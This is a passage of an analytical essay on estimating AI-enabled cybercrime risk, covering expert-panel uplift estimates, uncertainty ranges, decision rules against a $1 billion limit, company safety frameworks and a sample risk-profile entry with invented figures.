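So the two panels may disagree less about the future than their headline figures suggest. They disagree partly about whether many small losses add up to a catastrophe, which regulators also have to decide. According to *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single large events, whereas cybercrime causes damage through many separate incidents. The report notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act could also cover AI that makes many smaller attacks possible. An organiser who wants a usable estimate should ask separately about the largest single event and the yearly total.

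### Benchmarks and attack records

Murray and colleagues made their estimates depend on benchmark scores, so the best scores on Cybench and BountyBench determine which of their experts' answers apply. In October 2025 the strongest systems had solved about half of Cybench and five BountyBench tasks. Those scores are more than a year old, and the best score on a fixed set of tasks can only rise, so today's best scores are at least that high.

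The 2025 studies treated a system that could solve a whole benchmark as hypothetical. Once such a system exists, the experts' answers for the hardest tasks become estimates about the present. In the ransomware study, the median answers for the hardest task implied about six times as many attempted attacks a year. The fact that a system solved the benchmark can't show whether these estimates are right. The risk models also can't distinguish that system from a stronger one, because both get full marks.

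Official counts for autumn 2026, such as the breaches that organisations report to regulators, can show whether recorded attacks rose as predicted while AI improved. These counts test large predictions better than small ones. A sixfold rise in ransomware attempts against small firms should be visible even in poor data, but a 20% rise could easily come from a change in reporting rules or one unusually active gang.

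The experts assumed that criminals had full access to the system, so records showing no large rise would count against the sixfold estimate only to the extent that criminals really had it. Developers may have kept the strongest models behind safeguards, and gangs may need months to learn to use them. Records from a single autumn therefore can't show whether the estimate was wrong or the rise was delayed.

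A large rise wouldn't prove the estimate right either. If recorded ransomware cases rose by 40% in a year while a type of crime in which AI is little help rose by 30%, the general increase would explain most of the change, leaving only about 8% for AI or anything else specific to ransomware. Agencies could make such comparisons possible by publishing their counts by method of attack, though AI probably plays some part in every type of online crime.

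The records also contain mostly successful attacks. If the number of victims triples, criminals may have made three times as many attempts with the same success rate, or 1.5 times as many with twice the success rate. Researchers can use official counts to check the product of the experts' factors but not each factor, so errors in opposite directions could cancel unnoticed. Checking the success rate would also require counting failed attacks, and the best sources for those are security companies and insurers that see the attacks their customers stopped.

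Organisers can make better use of future records by collecting forecasts before the counts are published. They could ask the ransomware panel, for example, how many small firms will report an attack in autumn 2027 and what share of the cases investigators will link to AI. Each expert should answer twice, first assuming that criminals can freely use a system that solves all of Cybench and then assuming that they can't. Once the figures are published, the organisers can score whichever answer applies.

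## Putting uncertainty ranges into a risk profile

A risk profile gives the likelihood and severity of each risk scenario for an AI system, and the uncertainty about both. People use it to compare the system's risk with a limit, choose safeguards, and find out which evidence is missing.

An estimate can be compared with a limit only if both cover the same risk. Murray and colleagues note in their paper on method that a limit usually covers a whole category of risk, while a risk model covers one scenario, so somebody has to convert one to the scope of the other. If a developer accepts at most $1 billion a year in losses from AI-assisted crime, and one ransomware scenario makes up about a tenth of such crime, the limit for that scenario is about $100 million. The one-tenth share is also a judgement, so the profile should state it.

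Choosing safeguards requires less accurate estimates than judging whether a system exceeds a risk limit. If every estimate in a profile is three times too high, the safeguards will still be in the right order, but the system may be wrongly judged to exceed the limit.

To decide what evidence to collect next, analysts work out which input contributes most to the uncertainty of the result. Abrahamsson did this in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2002) for one type of leak from an ammonia tank. The frequency of the leak had an absolute correlation of about 0.96 with the risk to someone 300 metres away, and no other input reached 0.2, so the obvious next step was to collect more data on leaks. In the nine cyber scenarios that Murray and colleagues studied, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single experiment would narrow the ranges much.

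### Six levels of detail

How much uncertainty a risk profile should show depends on the decision it supports. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguished six levels of detail in treating uncertainty, which the table applies to ransomware.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard, without an estimate | Criminals could use the system to write ransomware |
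| 1 | The worst possible loss | Every company in the world loses its data |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The worst year that one could reasonably expect |
| 3 | A best estimate | The mean or median yearly loss |
| 4 | One probability distribution | The chance of each possible loss, from all sources of uncertainty together |
| 5 | A family of distributions | A separate curve for each expert or theory |

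Level 0 is enough if a safeguard is cheap and obviously worthwhile. Level 1 rarely helps, because someone can always imagine a worse case. Engineers often use plausible upper bounds, but Abrahamsson points out that nobody can tell how cautious each bound is, so it is hard to compare two options. In one calculation for the ammonia tank, the worst-case concentration was nearly four times the 95th percentile from a simulation of the same leak.

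Even a full distribution can hide the most important choice, such as which statistical model to use. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) describes how analysts fitted two models to the same data on workers exposed to dioxin and used each to estimate the dose that changes the risk of cancer by 1%. One model gave 1.38 nanograms per kilogram and the other gave 18.6, 13 times as much. A range from either model alone would not show this disagreement, but a family of curves would.

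Murray and colleagues work at level 4, since their simulation combines all nine experts' estimates into one distribution. A decision about releasing an AI system probably needs level 5 when experts disagree as much as these nine did.

### Variation between years and ignorance about the average

Future cybercrime losses are uncertain because nobody knows the long-run average, and because losses would vary from year to year even if the average were known. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, illustrates the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty with a die that may be unbalanced. Examining the die can determine whether it is balanced, but not what the next throw will be.

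Suppose an attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion, and experts think its yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The expected loss is then either $100 million or $1 billion a year, and the chance of an attack next year is 5.5%, the average of the two. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one attack is 18% if the yearly chance is 1% and 88% if it is 10%, or 53% on average. An analyst who treated 5.5% as a known yearly chance would get 68%. Replacing the range with its average therefore makes no difference to a decision about one year, but it matters when a developer publishes a model that nobody can recall, because the risk then lasts for many years.

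Murray and colleagues simulate only the experts' ignorance, not the role of chance in any given year, so their results are average yearly losses. They say their method could support claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damage, or 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. Only the second kind of claim follows from the simulation. In the power grid example, the experts are 50% confident that expected damage exceeds $500 million a year, but the chance of any damage next year is 5.5%. A reader who took 50% as the chance of losing that much next year would overestimate it at least ninefold.

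Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. They list a two-level simulation, which could calculate it, as a possible extension. In Abrahamsson's demonstration of the method, an outer loop draws values for the quantities that nobody knows, and an inner loop then draws values for the quantities that vary by chance, such as the wind. Each pass of the outer loop produces one exceedance curve, which shows the probability that the result is larger than each possible amount. Abrahamsson ran the outer loop 40 times, with 10,000 draws in each pass. The distance between the 40 curves shows how much is unknown, and the shape of each curve shows the variation due to chance. According to the National Academies, analysts of earthquake risk at nuclear power plants and other critical facilities already examine both kinds of uncertainty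 in full.

### Nine experts and a limit of $1 billion

Suppose criminals could use a new AI system to break into a software supplier and send ransomware to its customers. Eight experts estimate the expected yearly loss from such attacks at $0.1 billion, and a ninth estimates it at $10 billion. The system's developer has promised to hold it back if the expected loss is above $1 billion.

The mean of the nine answers is $1.2 billion, which is over the limit. The median is $0.1 billion, far below it. If each expert is equally likely to be right, there is an 11% chance that the expected loss is over the limit. All three summaries are correct, so whoever chooses which of them to use also decides whether the developer may release the system.

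The nine experts may have similar views of an ordinary year. The table shows three points on each expert's exceedance curve, and there the ninth expert differs from the others mainly in expecting an occasional disaster.

| Loss in one year | Each of the eight experts | Ninth expert | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50 million | 90% | 99% | 91% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.5% | 15% | 2.1% |
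| Over $50 billion | practically 0% | 8% | 0.9% |

The chance that next year's loss exceeds $1 billion is therefore about 2%, while the chance that the *expected* loss exceeds $1 billion is 11%. A profile that gives "the probability of exceeding the limit" without specifying which of the two it means could be wrong by a factor of five.

Every way of reporting the panel's answers leaves something out.

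| Form | What it would show here | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1.2 billion a year | No expert expects a loss close to this |
| Mean with the middle half of the answers | $1.2 billion, with a range from $0.1 billion to $0.1 billion | The reason why the mean is outside the range |
| Mean with a 90% range | $1.2 billion, with a range from $0.1 billion to $10 billion | Nobody gave an answer between the two ends |
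| One exceedance curve | A 2.1% chance of losing over $1 billion next year | Eight experts think the chance is much lower and one thinks it is much higher |
| One curve per expert | Eight low curves and one high one | A single figure to compare with the limit |
| Qualitative band | "Low" or "severe", depending on the summary | Nearly everything else |

In the charts that Murray and colleagues published for their human panel, the mean falls outside its own error bars, which looks like a mistake. This happens because the bars cover only the middle half of a distribution that is heavily skewed towards large losses. A 90% range would have been a better choice.

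For most profiles, the mean with a 90% range seems right for the main entry, with each expert's curve available as supporting detail. A band label such as "severe" is useful only if the organisers have defined it in numbers beforehand.

### Rules for deciding

A limit also needs a rule for which part of the distribution to compare with it. Abrahamsson argues that regulators have to agree on this before anyone can legitimately use such limits. The table applies several possible rules to the nine experts' estimates of the expected loss.

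| Rule | Result | Over the $1 billion limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.1 billion | No |
| Mean | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| 80th percentile | $0.1 billion | No |
| 95th percentile | $10 billion | Yes |
| Allow at most a 5% chance of being over the limit | 11% chance | Yes |
| Allow at most a 20% chance of being over the limit | 11% chance | No |
| Worst credible expert | $10 billion | Yes |

The argument for using the mean is that a government or company that makes many decisions will lose least in total if it goes by expected losses. The Institute of Medicine also warns that deciding by the tail of a distribution usually wastes scarce resources. However, the mean can depend on one expert's answer. If the ninth expert had said $8 billion, the mean would have been $0.98 billion and the developer could have released the system. Paté-Cornell also shares Kaplan and Garrick's view that an expected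 value is not enough when extreme losses matter more.

Using an upper percentile adds caution, and analysts can state exactly how much. With nine experts, though, the estimate jumps from $0.1 billion to $10 billion at about the 89th percentile, so a small change in the percentile chosen near that point reverses the verdict. Caution also compounds if analysts use an upper percentile for every input. If they multiply the 95th percentiles of four independent, equally uncertain lognormal factors, the true product will exceed their result only about once in 2,000 times, rather than the one time in 20 they intended. The Institute of Medicine calls this compounding conservatism and says it is unclear how common the problem is in practice. Analysts can avoid it by applying the percentile only to the final distribution.

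According to the Institute of Medicine, a rule about the probability of crossing the limit is typical of probabilistic risk analysis because it makes the decision-maker state openly how much risk is tolerable. But the rule ignores how far the loss goes beyond the limit, so an 11% chance of losing $1.1 billion and an 11% chance of losing $10 billion give the same result.

Using the most pessimistic credible expert's estimate is reasonable when the harm would be irreversible and that expert may know something the others don't. But larger panels will produce more alarming results under this rule. If one qualified person in 20 would give an estimate as high as $10 billion, a panel of nine has a 37% chance of including at least one of them and a panel of 30 has a 79% chance. The rule also lets one member's high estimate decide the result, which is a problem if, as Paté-Cornell warns, some experts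 try to steer the decision towards their own preferences. Organisers would need to set a test of credibility, such as performance on seed questions, before seeing the estimates.

For financial losses that a society can absorb, the mean is probably the best default. For mass deaths, a limit on their probability makes more sense, because savings elsewhere cannot make up for them. In either case, the developer should choose the rule before the panel meets, and say in the profile if removing one expert would reverse the result.

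### What happened with nuclear reactors

American regulators faced the same problem in the 1970s. A committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated the error bands around them. The committee still supported the use of probabilistic methods.

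NUREG-1150, the later study of five plants, presented its results as distributions. For the frequency of damage to the reactor core, for example, it gave the 5th percentile, median, mean and 95th percentile. Its analysts could publish the whole distribution without choosing which figure to compare with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, because the Commission had already chosen the mean in a 1986 policy statement.

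AI developers could adopt this division of labour now, but they would have less evidence to work from. Reactor analysts had failure records for pumps, valves and pipes. Analysts of AI-assisted crime have no comparable records of AI's effect, so their ranges should be wider. If a panel's ranges for AI uplift are narrower than those of a reactor study, readers should suspect overconfidence.

Records can mislead too. According to the Institute of Medicine, the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated in the 1980s that a Category 4 hurricane would strike New Orleans once in 100 years, although two hurricanes of Category 3 or higher had struck the coast nearby in the preceding 20 years. The models also left out the weakening of the city's flood defences over time. After Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005, investigators called on the Corps to be more explicit about uncertainty. The Corps's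 *Principles of Risk Analysis for Water Resources* (2017) requires analysts to report a range of values, with likelihoods where possible, and to include the overall confidence in the results in every decision document. A similar requirement would suit AI risk profiles, because attackers and defenders are changing faster than flood defences do.

### Legal requirements and company frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers four systemic risks, which Murray and colleagues list as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the result as numbers, bands or words such as "moderate", and they don't have to give an uncertainty range. Instead, they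 must include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that may not work.

Requiring a safety margin is sensible, but the margin is hard to check without an uncertainty range. If a company's best estimate is $0.5 billion and its limit is $1 billion, the margin is a factor of two. That is ample if the estimate is probably right to within 20%, but it gives little protection if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. An outsider who knows only that the company rated the risk "moderate" can't judge the margin.

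*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, January 2026) is the best comparison of the companies' own frameworks. It found that their cyber thresholds generally lacked explicit probabilities. Most describe a capability that triggers extra precautions. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low or medium skill, and Amazon's to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled one. Google's is closest to a risk estimate, since it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for "severe".

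A few of the frameworks do contain numbers.

| Company | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | A tenfold reduction | An expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure |
| Meta | One month or more | The time that human experts would need to find the flaws that the AI system finds |
| OpenAI (2023 draft, since removed) | More than a twofold gain | Time saved on important cyber tasks |
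| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The size of a catastrophic misuse event |

The first three are about an attacker's costs and time, so comparing them with an expected loss requires bridging the inference gap. xAI's figures define a catastrophe but don't set an acceptable probability for one. There is therefore little to compare a panel's estimate with, however good the estimate is.

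Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no cut-offs, which count a system just below the line as safe, and to vague words that companies can reinterpret as their systems improve. They also criticise comparing a new system with existing ones instead of with a world without AI. If a company allows each release to increase the risk by up to 20% over the previous one, the risk after five releases could be about 2.5 times as high without any release breaking the rule.

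### The Berkeley proposal

Jackson and colleagues propose that developers and researchers use Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which quantities influence others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. In their example on phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving access), the quantities include the credibility of the message and the rate at which defenders detect it. Given new evidence about one quantity, a computer updates the probabilities of all the others. Users can also work backwards from a successful attack to its likely causes, or vary one input to see how much the final risk changes.

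To weigh expert opinions against data, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of AI-written phishing emails will get past a filter, and the organisers treat this as 20 observed emails, six of which got through. A test then finds that 48 out of 80 emails get through. The combined estimate is (6 + 48) / (20 + 80), or 54%. If the organisers had treated the opinion as 200 observations, the combined estimate would have been 39%. Scores on seed questions would be a better basis for choosing the number of observations than an expert's confidence.

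The proposal is a little too optimistic about missing data. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulations typically need historical data. But Murray and colleagues run a Monte Carlo simulation on a simple Bayesian network using experts' uplift estimates. Either method can produce an answer without historical data, but that answer is only as good as the experts' estimates. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too little data for a complex network and that somebody has to keep it up to date.

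The final output would be a probability for each level of risk, such as "high" or "intolerable". If a network gives "intolerable" a probability of 11%, the developer still needs a rule for deciding what to do, as it did with the nine experts. Jackson and colleagues accept this, and say that defining an intolerable risk is a question for society, not statistics.

### Objections to using the numbers

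A common objection to numerical estimates is false precision. A figure of $1.2 billion looks like a measurement, and readers tend to remember it after they have forgotten the range. Defenders of numbers reply that verbal descriptions are just as uncertain but hide it. Paté-Cornell argues that purely qualitative ratings don't allow a rational comparison of risks and usually ignore how one failure makes another more likely. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing visible happens, its makers have to review it, whereas almost any outcome can be reconciled with a prediction of a "significant" rise.

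This is a good reason to use numbers, but not to use unnecessary digits. "Roughly $1 billion, and possibly ten times more or less" conveys what a panel knows better than "$1.2 billion". Rounding would also discourage people from treating $0.98 billion and $1.02 billion as different when the limit is $1 billion.

A more worrying objection is that people can use numbers to justify a decision they have already made. After seeing the nine answers, a developer who wants to release a system could choose the median, and a critic who wants to stop it could choose the mean, both without lying. Paté-Cornell recommends keeping the decision-maker's preferences out of the estimate and bringing them in afterwards. The Institute of Medicine describes a case in which this worked. A scientific committee estimated the cancer risk from drinking water at four concentrations of arsenic and left the Environmental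 Protection Agency to decide which risk was acceptable. With AI, the developer often pays for the estimate, sets the limit and makes the decision, so keeping its preferences out of the estimate requires an outside body, or at least a rule that the developer publishes in advance.

The meaning of a word is even easier to change than a number, though, and the change is harder to notice. OpenAI's removal of its twofold figure was visible, although Jackson and colleagues could not find out the reason for it. Few people would notice if a company began to interpret "meaningful" more generously.

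Some critics think such probabilities shouldn't inform policy at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in 2024 about the risk of human extinction from AI. They argued that a forecast deserves trust if it comes from a record of similar events, a well-tested theory, or people with a proven ability to make that kind of forecast, and that estimates of extinction risk are backed by none of these. They also argued that governments restricting people's freedom owe them reasons they can examine, and that somebody's degree of belief is not such a reason.

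The usual reply is that governments have to assume something about the risk, because doing nothing amounts to assuming it is small, and it is better to state that assumption than to hide it. This shows that a decision needs some assumption about the risk, but not that a panel's 3% is a better one than 0.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for extinction, where panels disagree by large factors and nobody can check their estimates against outcomes, but it is weaker for ransomware, where experts start from records of actual attacks and part of each estimate can eventually be checked.

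A profile should therefore be allowed to contain scenarios without a number. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) points out that there is no valid way to quantify some important elements of risk. For these, describing the scenario and the evidence that would make it more or less plausible is more honest than giving a probability.

### Deciding without a single probability

Analysts who distrust a single number can use a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability. For example, they might give the ninth expert a 5% to 30% chance of being right instead of one in nine. The expected loss is then between about $0.6 billion and $3.1 billion, so the analysis can't show whether the system is over the $1 billion limit, which accurately reflects what the panel knows.

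The same approach lets analysts leave the connections between events unspecified. Suppose there is a 20% chance that criminals get an AI system without safeguards and a 30% chance that defenders repair a certain flaw too late. The chance of both is 6% if the two are independent, but it could be anything from zero to 20% if nobody knows how they are connected. Abrahamsson recommends a related method mainly as a check on simulations, because it shows how much the assumption of independence narrows their results. But the ranges can become too wide to be useful, and large models take a lot of computing, which is one reason Murray and colleagues didn't use imprecise probabilities.

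Robust decision methods instead start from the options, with the aim of finding one that works acceptably whichever expert is right. In an invented example, open release of the system would bring benefits of $1.5 billion a year, while access through the company's own service would bring $1.1 billion and prevent 90% of the losses. The table shows the yearly benefit minus the loss, in billions of dollars. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in that case.

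| Option | If the eight experts are right | If the ninth is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | +1.4 | −8.5 | 8.6 |
| Access with safeguards | +1.09 | +0.1 | 0.31 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Access with safeguards has the smallest regret and is the only option with a positive result in both cases. Open release has a higher expected value only if the chance that the ninth expert is right is below about 3.5%. People who put that chance between 5% and 30% can therefore agree on access with safeguards even if they disagree about whether the system is over the limit.

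Robust methods share a weakness with the rule of the worst credible expert: the result depends on which cases are on the list, so the organisers still have to decide which views are credible. If a tenth expert expected losses of $1 trillion a year, access with safeguards would lose about $99 billion in that case, and not releasing the system would have the smallest regret. The results also depend on the safeguards working as well as the developer expects, and the profile should give the evidence for that.

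### A model entry

A range shows what the experts believe, but readers also need to know what that belief is based on. Resources' *How Certain Is That Environmental Risk Estimate* splits the risk estimate for a pollutant into six elements, such as the quantity released and the number of people exposed, and grades how well scientists understand each one. A cyber profile could use three grades: A if records or tests measure the quantity directly, B if they measure something similar, and C if the estimate is based on judgement alone. The grades would also help readers spot suspicious ranges, such as a narrow one graded C.

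The entry below uses the nine experts' answers. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A criminal group uses the system to break into a software supplier and send ransomware to its customers |
| Conditions | Access through the developer's service, with attackers assumed to get past its safeguards; worldwide losses to victims in 2027; defences as of December 2026 |
| Baseline | $0.08 billion a year without AI (90% range: $0.02 billion to $0.3 billion) |
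| Expected loss with the system | Mean of about $1 billion a year, median of $0.1 billion (90% range: $0.1 billion to $10 billion) |
| Variation between years | About a 2% chance that the loss in 2027 exceeds $1 billion; one exceedance curve per expert in the appendix |
| Expert disagreement | Eight experts say $0.1 billion and one says $10 billion. They disagree about whether the system could hide malicious code in a software update that reaches thousands of firms |
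| Limit and rule | The unrounded mean must not exceed $1 billion. The developer published this rule before the panel met |
| Result | Over the limit, at $1.2 billion. Without the ninth expert, the mean would be $0.1 billion |
| Test of the panel | On 20 seed questions, the experts' 90% ranges contained the true value 13 times on average, so the ranges are probably too narrow |
| Evidence grade | Number of attackers: C. Attempts: B. Chance of success with the system: C. Damage: B |
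| Most useful new evidence | A trial in which the system tries to hide code in a simulated supplier's updates |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the developer releases a stronger system, changes the safeguards or completes the trial |

The entry leaves out the decision, which the developer should record separately, with its reasons, so that readers can accept the estimate and still dispute the decision. For example, if the developer decides to offer access with safeguards even though the mean is over the limit, it would have to explain publicly why it is departing from its own rule.

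The expiry date matters because an old estimate looks the same as a new one. The panel judged a particular system against the defences of December 2026, and Murray and colleagues expect cyber risk models to need constant updating and, eventually, replacement. After 30 June 2027, users of the profile should treat the entry as missing until a panel has reviewed it.
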